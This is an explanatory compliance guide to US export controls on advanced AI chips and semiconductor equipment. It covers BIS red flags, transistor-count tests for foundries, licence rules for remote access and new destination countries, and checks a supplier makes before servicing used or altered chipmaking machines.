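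A first purchase after October 2022 is the weakest of these signs, because on its own it mostly identifies newcomers to a growing industry. BIS chose that date because the controls began then, and a company that appeared afterwards may exist to get around them. But demand for AI chips rose enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and thousands of honest companies bought their first advanced chips in 2023 or later as a result. A business plan, real customers and a lease on a building would usually explain the lack of earlier purchases.

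The electricity supply is a much better test, because it is hard to fake. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 95 of them need about 950 kilowatts before any cooling. If the building has a 300-kilowatt connection, the customer can run fewer than a third of the servers it has ordered. If the customer is waiting for a larger connection, it will have a contract and a date from the utility company. Without these, the supplier has good reason to think most of the servers are going somewhere else.

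A change of payer can also be innocent, since corporate groups often pay through a central treasury and lenders sometimes pay suppliers directly. The supplier should be able to connect the payer to the customer through ownership records or a loan agreement. Payment from an unrelated trading company in another country suggests that the named customer is buying for someone else.

Flag 17 applies when a buyer is known to develop or produce items for companies in Macau or a D:5 country that are involved with supercomputers. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A company that assembles servers for many clients might trigger the flag because of one of them. It could resolve the flag by showing that the chips in this order are for a different client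 and giving the supplier a way to confirm where they went.

### Counting transistors at the foundry

A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed, and it may not know what those chips can do. A designer that wants a restricted AI chip can therefore describe it as something weaker. Flag 19, which BIS added in October 2023, gives foundries a way to test the description.

The flag covers products that contain both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It applies when a foundry knows that it is making, or seeks to make, such a product for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, at a facility that produces advanced-node chips. BIS lets the foundry estimate the transistor count in two ways.

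The quick way is to multiply the area of the die by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. For a 600-square-millimetre die and a process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre:

600 × 90 million = 54 billion

That is above 50 billion, but the estimate assumes that the designer packed the whole die as tightly as the process allows, which real designs don't do. BIS acknowledges that the result may be much higher than the true number. A result below the threshold is therefore enough to clear a chip, but a result above it doesn't reliably show that the chip exceeds the threshold. At this density, any single die smaller than about 555 square millimetres can be cleared without further work.

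In a close case, the foundry can use its design-verification software to estimate the transistor count from the GDS file, the layout the designer supplies for manufacturing. If the estimate is 45 billion, the die is below the threshold, and flag 19 no longer applies to it as long as the package contains no other dies from the same foundry. If the estimate is 52 billion, the die still meets the first condition.

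The second condition for flag 19 is high-bandwidth memory, so a product with 54 billion transistors and ordinary memory does not raise the flag. The foundry often can't tell from the die which memory the product will have, because another company may add the memory during packaging. The foundry has to ask the designer or the packager, or check the layout for the connections that high-bandwidth memory needs.

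Many AI chips consist of several smaller dies, called chiplets, in one package. If a foundry knows this about a chip, it must add up the transistors in all the chiplets it makes for that chip, so two chiplets of 30 billion transistors each count as 60 billion. It need not count chiplets made by another foundry. If the designer orders one chiplet from each of two foundries, each foundry counts only 30 billion, and neither has a flag 19 to resolve.

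### From a red flag to a presumption

Fifteen months after introducing flag 19, BIS concluded that the flag and its other measures had not done enough. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can meet the performance thresholds of ECCN 3A090, and the flag offers no guidance on them. A customer can order a die just under the threshold and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. Some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, so it cannot make the more accurate of the two estimates. Even a foundry allowed to open the file can have trouble working out the chip's performance from it.

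BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof in its 2025 rule. Flag 19 lets a foundry proceed unless it notices something suspicious, but under the 2025 rule BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, the entry for powerful data-centre chips, until someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies to foundries and to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs). It covers any logic chip that meets the advanced-node thresholds, which can include chips for phones or cars.

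The rule gives three ways to overcome the presumption, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out:

1. An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or other statement that the chip's performance is below the 3A090.a limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count of the finished package is below a set limit.
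3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes a similar attestation.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, below the 50 billion in flag 19. The 600-square-millimetre die exceeds it on either estimate, 54 billion or 45 billion. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a die reaches the limit at about 333 square millimetres. BIS preferred to rely on the manufacturing node and the transistor count because the companies that make and package the chip can verify them. But the count only approximates performance, so a large chip with no AI use can exceed the limit, and its designer then has to take the first route.

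In November 2026, BIS narrowed the second and third routes. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, neither route is now open to designers that are located or have their ultimate parent in a country of concern (groups D:1, D:4 and D:5), or to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers must themselves be approved or authorised. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip under the transistor limit and have it made in South Korea or Taiwan.

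이 adds that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the closed routes, and that six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung. Sales staff at a Korean foundry now have to establish where a designer and its ultimate parent are based before discussing transistor counts, because a count of 10 billion does not help if they are based in Singapore.

Under a BIS rule published in the Federal Register in April 2026, BIS must receive those designers' applications for approved status by December 31, 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorised designers for 180 days. A foundry that relies on a designer's authorised status should therefore record both the status and its expiry date.

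A foundry can rely on an attestation only until a red flag appears. If a datasheet describes a modest networking chip but the die is very large and has connections for several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the foundry has to resolve the discrepancy, no matter who signed the datasheet.

### Licences for five more countries

The November 2026 rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Before the rule took effect, a supplier with an order from Malaysia mainly had to decide whether anything about the customer was suspicious. Now it needs a licence even if nothing is, unless an exclusion applies. Following an executive order, the rule refers to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI", so those are the terms to search for in its text.

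The main exclusion is for customers that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster notes that the supplier must report these transactions. The exclusion gives smugglers a reason to claim an American parent, so a supplier should verify the claim instead of copying it from the order form. A newly formed Delaware company that owns a Malaysian data centre but is itself owned by someone else is not an ultimate parent.

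Some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day saving clause if they meet certain conditions. Red flags also matter for countries outside the five. If smugglers can no longer easily send chips through Malaysia, they will try somewhere else, so a sudden rise in orders from a country with few data centres would be a reason to look more closely. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may add to the list.

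### Data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies

A Chinese company can rent chips instead of smuggling them, and for years the export rules largely did not cover such rentals. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's position to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Norway, for example, could buy its chips lawfully and rent them to a customer in Shanghai who could not have imported them.

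BIS (2026) said in a press release that the new rule would treat remote access more like physical shipments, which are already controlled. Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies with an ultimate parent there count too, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is covered. BIS will review applications case by case.

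"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The EAR define a chip's TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in AI models. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

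Chipmakers normally count the two steps separately in their published speeds, so for those figures TPP is simply the speed times the bit length. The speed must be for dense calculations, without the shortcut of skipping zeros that some manufacturers use in their headline figures. Nvidia's specifications for the most powerful version of the H100 give about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

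989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

About 760 of these chips therefore reach the limit, or 95 servers of eight. The number depends heavily on the model:

| Nvidia chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, PCIe card | 756 | about 12,100 | about 990 |
| H100, SXM module | 989 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
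| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 330 |

A data centre that replaces 500 rented H100 modules with 500 B200s goes from about 7.9 million to 18 million TPP. This takes it over the limit without adding a customer or a server rack, so a supplier that treats the order as a routine replacement could miss the crossing.

Only the computing power provided to the companies in question counts towards the limit, so a supplier has to ask how a data centre divides its capacity. It also has to ask whether the data centre is linked to others. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a single unit. If a provider rents 400 H100 modules to a Chinese company at each of two sites, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.6 million and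 the rule applies.

The rule is less clear about several Chinese customers that each rent a modest amount. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule and to "an entity" in its account of the licence requirement. A cautious supplier would add the customers' rentals together, at least until BIS clarifies the point. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and will probably receive many about the threshold and how to add up sites.

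A customer might say that it wants the chips for a commercial recommender system, such as one that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. These systems are exempt from the licence requirement. A Chinese retailer may therefore be able to rent 1,000 H100s without a licence to recommend shoes, but it would need one to train a large language model on them. Because the chips are the same in both cases, the supplier needs evidence of how they are used. A provider that never checks what its customers run will struggle to produce that evidence.

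A supplier cannot avoid the rule by selling a foreign-made server with American chips inside. A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled US content can ordinarily fall outside the EAR under the *de minimis* rules, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exclusion doesn't apply if anyone reexporting or transferring the product knows of the forbidden use.

Nvidia appears to have begun tightening its own conditions before the rule came out. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company set a threshold of 51 percent non-Chinese revenue for foreign cloud providers. A supplier can easily check this from a customer's accounts, but it still has to ask about computing power, which the BIS limit is based on. A large provider could earn only 10 percent of its revenue from Chinese companies and still rent them thousands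 of chips, while a small one could earn most of its revenue from them and stay far below 760 H100s.

In the now defunct flag 28, BIS told cloud providers to ask whether a customer meant to export a trained model, because a provider would have aided a violation if the customer sent the model's weights abroad electronically without a licence. The new control depends on the amount of computing power instead.

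Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027 (90 days after November 19, 2026) or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so a data centre that applies in February will probably be too late. From that date, a supplier with an order from an established cloud provider should ask whether the provider needed such a licence and, if so, ask to see it.

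A data centre's past use may also matter. Morrison Foerster says that in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 give the operators a serious argument that they did nothing wrong. But if BIS is right about a particular data centre, General Prohibition Ten could apply to the chips already installed there, and a supplier would have to consider this before agreeing to expand or repair the cluster.

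## Service requests for equipment with an uncertain licence history

When a customer asks for a repair, the supplier can check who the customer is and what it makes, as it would for a new order, but it may also have to find out how the customer got the machine. BIS wrote flag 22 for this problem. The flag can apply to any item with an uncertain licence history, but it matters most for chipmaking machines, which can run for decades and pass through several owners.

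### The wording of flag 22

The flag's first condition is that a supplier receives "an order or request related to an item", which here means the machine. An order for a replacement pump meets this condition. So does a request from someone who does not own the machine, such as a contractor who emails to ask for a wiring diagram.

The flag applies only to an item that "would require" a licence for export, reexport or in-country transfer. BIS does not specify whether this means under today's rules or under those in force when the item moved. If only today's rules count, the flag doesn't cover a machine that needed a licence for China in mid-2024 but wouldn't need one now, even though someone may have moved it unlawfully. When BIS introduced the flag in December 2024, it described a supplier who is unsure whether a movement "was properly authorized", which suggests that the rules at the time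 of the move count. That reading also fits the flag's purpose better, because the ban on servicing depends on a past violation.

The licence can be one from BIS "or another jurisdiction that maintains controls on the item", so a missing Korean or Dutch licence can raise the flag. This is a little odd because section 764.2(e), which the flag is meant to help suppliers obey, covers only violations of American export law. A toolmaker does not breach it by repairing a machine after a broker broke only Korean law.

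BIS doesn't explain why it included foreign licences, but one reason may be that it waives its own licence requirement for some foreign-made machines if the country they leave has equivalent controls. The foreign government's licence may then have been the only check on the sale. A shipment without the necessary foreign licence may also have travelled on false papers, in which case it may have broken American rules as well.

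The red flag also requires "uncertainty about the license history". In BIS's example, the supplier has information that the end user did not get a required licence, or probably could not have got one. That is good reason for suspicion, but the phrase itself could describe almost any second-hand machine with a lost invoice. BIS's general guidance supports a narrower reading, because it lets suppliers rely on what they have been told unless something abnormal comes to their attention, such as a serial number for a machine that should be in another country. A toolmaker that installed a machine itself and finds it at the same address, with the same owner, has no reason to re-examine its licence history.

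Until the supplier resolves the flag, it may not proceed with "further transactions related to the item". The pause applies to the machine, whoever the customer is. A toolmaker that postpones the repair but keeps sending filters for the same machine has not paused, and selling the machine to a new owner does not resolve the flag.

BIS refers to requests to service, install, upgrade "or otherwise maintain" the item. In its explanation of the rule, it wrote "otherwise support" instead, which would more clearly include advice by telephone. The difference probably has little practical effect, because General Prohibition Ten already covers all kinds of servicing.

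BIS extended the comment period for the December 2024 rule by six weeks, to March 14, 2025, and the docket recorded 13 comments. The US-China Business Council represents about 270 American companies that do business in China. In its *USCBC Comment on 2024 and 2025 Semiconductor Rules* (2025), the council asks BIS to drop its restrictions on servicing by US persons unless allied countries adopt matching ones, but it does not discuss flag 22. In the council's member survey, 75 percent of respondents named due diligence as one of their main difficulties in complying with export controls. That figure covers export controls generally, so it doesn't measure how much of the difficulty comes from used machines.

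### What servicing consists of

A toolmaker that services a machine may send technicians and spare parts, update the control software, renew software keys, read the machine's data remotely, advise on faults and train operators. Even if the machine's licence history is clean, the toolmaker has to check each part of the job, because much of it involves a new export.

| Service | What the supplier exports | What to check |
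|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Tools, test instruments and laptops; any technology the technician explains | Each item's ECCN; the rule on support by US persons |
| Spare part | The part | The part's ECCN, the user and the use |
| Software update | The software | The software's ECCN |
| Licence key | The key | The ECCN of the software it unlocks, or the matching software ECCN for hardware |
| Remote diagnosis | Nothing while the supplier only receives data; any fix or controlled instructions it sends back | The software or technology in the reply |
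| Advice and training | Technology, meaning technical information | The technology's ECCN, and where and to whom the supplier gives it |
| Repair at the supplier's depot | The repaired module, when it goes back | The module's ECCN, the user and the use |

A service visit is not itself an export, because a technician's labour is not an item, but an American technician may still need a licence under the US-person rule. BIS has excluded many employees of companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries from that requirement, so a toolmaker should check where the technician's employer is headquartered as well as the technician's nationality.

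Spare parts cause the most routine trouble. ECCN 3B001 covers both the machines it lists and components "specially designed" for them. The EAR's definition of that term excludes ordinary bolts, washers and similar hardware. A ceramic liner made for one model of etching chamber may therefore need a licence for China when the screws that hold it in place do not. The screws may also need one if the factory makes advanced-node chips or is on the Entity List.

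Some replacement parts can be shipped under a licence exception called RPL. The National Law Review describes it as covering replacement parts or repair tools "in controlled situations", and advises companies to confirm that the ECCN, destination and end user all qualify and to document why. RPL allows only one-for-one replacement, so a supplier can't use it to build up a customer's stock of spares. It also helps little with the most tightly controlled chipmaking machines in China, because the EAR rule out nearly all licence exceptions for them.

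The restrictions can differ between two machines in the same building. In December 2024, BIS created a licence exception, Restricted Fabrication Facility (RFF), for certain factories that need licences because of who they are but do not currently make advanced-node chips. BIS initially made one factory owner eligible. A supplier may use RFF to send eligible factories older kinds of equipment after giving BIS 45 days' notice, but may not use it to maintain or repair certain more advanced machines that reached the factory before December 5, 2024. A pump allowed under RFF for an older machine may therefore need a licence if the factory wants to fit it to a more advanced one.

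Software keys are easy to overlook because the customer already has the software. BIS requires a licence for a key whenever the software or hardware it unlocks would need one, even if the customer already uses the product. A licence requirement that BIS introduced after the original delivery applies to the next renewal. A toolmaker whose server renews keys automatically could therefore export a key without any employee looking at the request.

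An export licence for software or hardware also covers its key until the licence expires, unless BIS has excluded the key or required separate authorisation. The licence does not cover upgrades. BIS did not change its policies on keys that switch on a dormant feature of a product already in use, so a supplier has to check those keys separately.

When an engineer remotely diagnoses a machine in China, reading its pressure and temperature data sends nothing controlled to China, but uploading a corrected control program during the same call is an export of software. If the machine is in the most tightly controlled part of 3B001, the program will often fall under ECCN 3D002, which covers software specially designed to use such machines.

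Advice is harder to classify. ECCN 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing machines in 3B001. It usually won't cover instructions for cleaning a chamber, but it may cover a drawing that would let the factory make its own replacement part. The place of training matters too. Teaching controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in the United States is a "deemed export", which BIS excludes from its main country-based licence requirements for chipmaking equipment. If the engineer takes the course manual home, that is an ordinary export.

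### Past movements and today's shipment

A supplier has to determine whether each past movement of the machine was lawful under the rules in force at the time, and whether the part, software or advice it now wants to send needs a licence. The answers can differ because the questions concern different items and dates.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia lawfully imported an AI server in 2024, when the sale needed no licence. Under the November 2026 rule, a replacement processor may now need a licence, unless an exclusion or a licence exception applies. If the data centre sells the server to another Malaysian company, that sale may also need a licence, because the rule covers movements "to or within" the country, as Morrison Foerster notes.

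A toolmaker may not need a licence to supply a rubber seal to a factory in China, but it cannot fit the seal to a machine that it knows was smuggled in. A licence for a new part also does not show that the machine arrived lawfully, especially if the applicant did not disclose its doubts to BIS.

BIS has sometimes limited the effect of its guidance on equipment already in use. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* describes guidance on licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever in the world the chips are sent. BIS said that, "until further notice", it would not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips because of that guidance. This relief covers only operators whose activities comply with the EAR, so an operator that learns from its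 own records that a dealer smuggled its chips could not safely rely on it.

### Reconstructing the history of a machine

The toolmaker should start with the machine's serial numbers. Many chipmaking machines consist of a central platform with several process chambers attached, each with its own number. The toolmaker can compare photographs of all the number plates with its build records. If the platform went to Korea and one chamber went to Taiwan, they have separate histories. If a plate is missing, the control software may hold a copy of the number.

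The toolmaker should next establish who first bought the machine and where it was installed. The sales contract identifies the buyer, but that may have been a leasing company that never ran a factory. The installation report and the customer's acceptance certificate are better evidence of where the machine first operated. The toolmaker should also find out who the intended end user was at the time of export because, according to BIS, moving a machine from a warehouse to a factory in the same country is not an in-country transfer if that factory was already the intended end user.

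The toolmaker then classifies the machine as it was on each date it moved. Searching old versions of the control list for today's ECCN isn't enough, because ECCNs can change. In 2023, for example, BIS moved equipment from ECCN 3B090 into 3B001 and 3B002. It is more reliable to search by the machine's technical capabilities, as long as the toolmaker knows how the machine was configured at the time and whether a third party had altered it. The toolmaker also needs to know what the receiving factory made on that date and whether it was on the Entity List. Today's classification is a separate task, needed for the parts and software the toolmaker now wants to send.

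If a past movement of the machine needed a licence, the toolmaker should ask for a copy and check who held it, which machine and end user it covered, when it expired and what conditions BIS attached. A licence number in an email proves little, because the licence may have covered a different machine or factory. The toolmaker usually can't look up another company's licence, because US law restricts what the government may disclose about it.

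A missing licence number does not prove a violation, because the move may not have needed a licence or a licence exception may have applied. BIS has also let some factories in China receive certain items without individual licences under its Validated End-User programme. A Korean company that moved a machine to its own plant in China might have relied on that authorisation, and the toolmaker would have to check that it covered both the plant and the machine on the date of the move.

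Resale and relocation records should establish when the machine moved. An invoice shows only the sale date, which may be months earlier or later, so shipping documents, customs declarations and the dismantling team's report are better evidence. The toolmaker can compare these records with the machine's operating log. If a broker's invoice is dated November 2024 but the log shows the machine processing wafers in Korea in January 2025, the machine cannot have left in November, and the toolmaker should ask why the broker's paperwork suggests that it did.

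The last step is to identify the current user, which may not be the company that requested service. A leasing firm might own the machine, and a contractor might maintain it for a factory that neither has named. The toolmaker needs to know who operates the machine, what the factory makes and when the operator took possession. If the machine changed hands within China, that was an in-country transfer and may have needed a separate licence. The toolmaker should also recheck ownership if BIS lets its suspended rule on affiliates take effect in January 2027.

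### Why the records run out

The used-equipment trade makes a machine's licence history hard to reconstruct even when everyone has obeyed the law. When a factory closes, its owner may sell a whole production line to a broker or at auction. The engineers who knew the machines find other jobs, and the maintenance files may be left with no one responsible for them. A buyer of only two machines from the line may never receive their papers.

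Brokers have ordinary commercial reasons to say little about where a machine came from. A broker that reveals its source risks losing the next sale, because the customer could go straight to the seller. A broker may also store a machine for a year, remove a chamber to complete another order, and then sell what remains. The original toolmaker often learns of the resale only when the new owner asks for help.

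Licence history is often harder to verify for older machines because the EAR generally require companies to keep export records for only five years. A toolmaker that shipped a machine in 2019 could lawfully have discarded the file before receiving a service request in 2026. Toolmakers that expect to service machines for 20 years would do well to keep their records for at least that long.

A smuggler could offer any of these innocent explanations. The toolmaker mainly needs to know whether the export rules changed during a gap in the record, so it doesn't have to fill every gap. Suppose nobody can account for a machine during 2020, but its log and an old service report show that it was running in a Chinese factory by December 2021. BIS's first broad chip controls date from October 2022, so the toolmaker need only consider older restrictions for the missing year. A gap from July 2024 to March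 2025 is more serious, because new BIS equipment controls took effect during it.

### What a likely refusal implies

In flag 22, BIS cites a presumption of denial as a reason to doubt that anyone obtained a licence. This inference is strong only if the toolmaker already has reason to think the machine arrived after the licence requirement began.

Imagine 100 machines of one model in similar Chinese factories. Ninety arrived before the control, two arrived later with a licence, and eight arrived later without one. If the toolmaker knows only that a machine is one of the 100, the chance that it arrived unlawfully is 8 percent. If the toolmaker learns that the machine arrived after the control began, only ten machines remain possible:

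8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 80 percent

The numbers are invented, but they show why the date of arrival can matter more than the customer's reputation. The estimate also depends on the review policy. If BIS had reviewed applications case by case and licensed eight machines instead of two, the chance of an unlawful arrival would be 8 ÷ 16, or 50 percent. The supplier would still need an answer, but an honest customer would have a realistic chance of producing a licence.

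The relevant licensing policy is the one that applied to that factory when the machine was moved. For some equipment, BIS would have reviewed an application case by case if the factory made only older chips, but would normally have refused one for a Chinese company's advanced-node factory. The toolmaker therefore can't tell from the ECCN alone whether BIS was likely to have granted a licence. BIS can also grant a licence despite a presumption of denial, so a genuine licence that covers the machine resolves the doubt, however unlikely approval seemed.

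### An etching machine from Korea

Suppose an American toolmaker delivered an etching machine to a factory in Korea in 2019, and in December 2026 a factory in the Chinese city of Wuxi asks the toolmaker to repair it. The machine etches the deep holes for through-silicon vias in stacked memory. Assume that the Wuxi factory makes only older chips and has never been on the Entity List, and that the machine needed no licence for such a customer until the end of 2024.

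In the December 2024 rule, BIS added machines of this kind to the control list as 3B001.c.4. The entry covers equipment designed to etch through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute and with less than 2 percent non-uniformity. Companies did not have to comply with this entry until December 31, 2024, but the red flags applied from December 2, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. For most of that month, a supplier had to consider flag 22 even though the etching control did not yet require a licence.

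The toolmaker's position depends on when the machine left Korea:

| Machine left Korea | Did the new control require a licence? | What the toolmaker needs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | No, it did not exist | Reliable proof that the machine left before the control |
| December 12, 2024 | No, compliance was not yet mandatory | Proof of the exact shipping date |
| February 2025 | Yes | The licence, or proof that another authorisation covered the move |

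If a machine was at sea on December 31, the toolmaker would have to check the shipping documents against the conditions of BIS's savings clause, which can let a shipment already under way finish under the old rules. The toolmaker should also ask whether the move needed a Korean licence, since flag 22 covers foreign licences too.

A move in August 2024 would have needed no licence only if the assumptions about the machine and the factory are correct. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, covered other kinds of etching equipment. If the machine also met one of those descriptions, the move would already have needed a licence. The same would be true if the Wuxi factory had been making advanced-node chips, because the controls on such factories date from October 2022.

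Even if the machine entered China lawfully in August 2024, a later transfer may have needed a licence. Suppose a different Chinese factory bought it that August and sold it to the Wuxi factory in June 2025. The June sale changed the end user within China after the new control applied, so it needed its own licence. If instead the Wuxi factory had already ordered the machine when it was stored in a Shanghai warehouse for the autumn, its installation in January 2025 was not an in-country transfer. A broker that imported the machine without a buyer and found one only in January could not argue that no such transfer took place.

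Suppose the papers show that the machine went directly from Korea to Wuxi in August 2024 and has stayed there. That resolves the flag, but the toolmaker may still need a licence for some of what the repair requires. The faulty part is the chuck, which holds the wafer in place during etching. If the toolmaker specially designed the chuck for machines in 3B001.c.4, the chuck now needs a licence for China. A renewal key for the machine's control software also needs a licence if the software does. The toolmaker may be able to send ordinary screws without a licence, since the factory makes older chips and isn't on the Entity List.

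If the machine left Korea in February 2025 and the toolmaker concludes that nobody had authorisation, it cannot use the screws either. They may not need a licence themselves, but the toolmaker would be using them to service a machine it knows entered China unlawfully.

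## Service and upgrade requests for altered equipment

A toolmaker can have complete records for a machine and still have reason not to repair it. Suppose an American toolmaker delivered a machine to a Chinese factory in 2021 for making 28-nanometre chips. The sale was lawful and the machine has never moved or changed hands, so its licence history is clear. But in December 2026, a technician who comes to repair the machine finds that it contains a module the toolmaker never sold and that the factory seems to be making 14-nanometre chips.

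BIS's red flag 23 applies when a supplier receives a request to service, install, upgrade or otherwise maintain an item that a third party has altered since delivery to suit a "more advanced end use", if sending the item to that country for such a use would ordinarily need a licence. BIS treats the request as a sign that the item "is employed in a prohibited end use", and the supplier must resolve the flag before going further.

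To resolve flag 23, the supplier needs evidence of what the machine is doing now. An old licence or shipping record does little to help, because it shows that the machine arrived lawfully for 28-nanometre production, which nobody disputes. Such records can settle the matter when the doubt is about the machine's licence history.

That evidence may still reveal a past violation. If the factory switched the machine to 14-nanometre production in 2024, the switch was an in-country transfer and probably needed a licence. If the factory had no licence, General Prohibition Ten forbids the toolmaker to service the machine once the toolmaker knows of the violation.

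### When the factory makes advanced-node chips

Whether the new use is prohibited depends mainly on section 744.23 of the EAR, set out in BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. In the February 2025 version, a supplier needs a licence to send any item subject to the EAR if it knows the item is for developing or producing chips at a facility that produces advanced-node chips in Macau or a D:5 country. "Any item" includes EAR99 goods such as ordinary screws.

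The licence requirement depends on the facility, not on the machine. A pump for a 28-nanometre line needs a licence if a 14-nanometre line is running in the same building. BIS generally counts each building as a separate facility, but a bridge or tunnel between two buildings raises red flag 27.

A supplier also needs a licence for some items if it knows that a factory in China makes chips but does not know whether any are advanced-node chips. The requirement applies to items with ECCNs in Category 3, product groups B to E, which cover production and test equipment, materials, software and technology. If the customer refused to discuss its process, a chamber part in 3B001 would therefore need a licence, but an EAR99 screw would not need one under this provision.

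No licence exception overcomes either requirement, so a supplier can't use RPL, the exception for replacement parts. There are two exclusions:

- "Production" does not include assembly, testing or packaging that leaves the chip's technology level unchanged.
- The requirements do not apply to parties marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List, because their listings already require a licence for the same items.

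BIS will normally refuse an application for a factory whose owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It will normally approve one for a factory owned by a company from the United States or certain partner countries. It reviews applications case by case if a foreign-made item performs the same function and needs no licence under the section, so an applicant may want to show that a Japanese firm sells an equivalent part.

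A supplier that sent equipment under the RFF exception for older factories must also tell BIS within one business day of learning that the factory has started making advanced-node chips with it. Because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, that period might start when a technician sees the new production line, before the compliance department reads the visit report.

### American technicians and foreign-made machines

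Section 744.23 covers only items subject to the EAR. For a foreign-made machine that is not, BIS can still restrict the US persons who work on it, under section 744.6. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* gives the text as of August 2026, in which servicing includes maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishment. Unless an exclusion applies, the position is as follows:

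| Item not subject to the EAR | Factory in China | Does a US person need a licence to service it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any item used to develop or produce chips | Chinese-owned, known to make advanced-node chips | Yes |
| Item that matches an ECCN in Category 3, groups B to E | Chinese-owned, technology level unknown | Yes |
| Chipmaking machine on a specified list | Known to make only older chips | No, although delivering the machine would need one |

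"Chinese-owned" here means the factory's owner, or the owner's ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Korean company's plant in China therefore falls outside the first two rows. Section 744.23 still applies to parts sent there, because the section depends on where the plant is.

No licence exceptions apply to these restrictions, but a broad exclusion added in 2023 covers individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, as long as no Chinese-headquartered entity has a majority stake. A commenter had pointed out that no ally had told its own citizens that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. BIS (2023) replied that it had revised the rule to avoid unduly undermining Americans' ability to work for companies from allied countries.

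An American technician employed by a Dutch toolmaker can thus repair its machines at an advanced Chinese factory without a licence under section 744.6, but one employed by a Chinese repair contractor can't. A freelancer may need a licence to do the job for one client but not for another. The exclusion applies only to natural persons, so an American company that services such a machine can't rely on it for its own conduct. The restrictions don't cover purely clerical work, such as arranging shipment.

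Section 744.23 controls items, while these parts of section 744.6 control work on items outside the EAR, so neither seems to clearly cover an American technician's labour on an American machine that is lawfully in China. This gap is small in practice because technicians usually bring parts, software or technical instructions, and sending those for use at an advanced factory can require a licence.

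The gap between American and allied law is larger. McGuire (2025) testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched American controls on advanced Chinese factories, so those factories could still get tools, components and servicing from allied countries. The proposed MATCH Act would stop ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from selling or servicing chip machines in China at all, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

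### What a field engineer might notice

A supplier's field engineers are often the only outsiders who see a machine after delivery. In 2023 a commenter warned that Chinese foundries might resell production lines to companies making military products. BIS replied that such transfers already needed authorisation and that equipment exporters "typically have staff on-site". BIS seems to expect those staff to notice when something has changed, though an engineer fixing a pump will see only part of the factory.

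The clearest sign of alteration is a module that does not appear in the machine's build record. It may have come from a newer model, or from a company that does not normally supply the toolmaker. Factories also fit non-original parts to save money or because the original is out of production, so a cheaper vacuum pump is little reason for concern. The engineer has much more reason to ask questions about a more precise version of the part that determines how finely the machine can work.

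Changed control software is another warning sign, particularly if the toolmaker never issued that version. The change may be innocent, since factories often connect their machines to their own production systems, and a contractor may have modified the software for that purpose. The engineer can usually tell the toolmaker which functions have changed, even without knowing why.

Settings can also lie outside the range the toolmaker specified at delivery. A fault or careless adjustment could produce one odd value, but if several settings have changed together and the machine runs reliably with them, somebody probably chose them for a different process.

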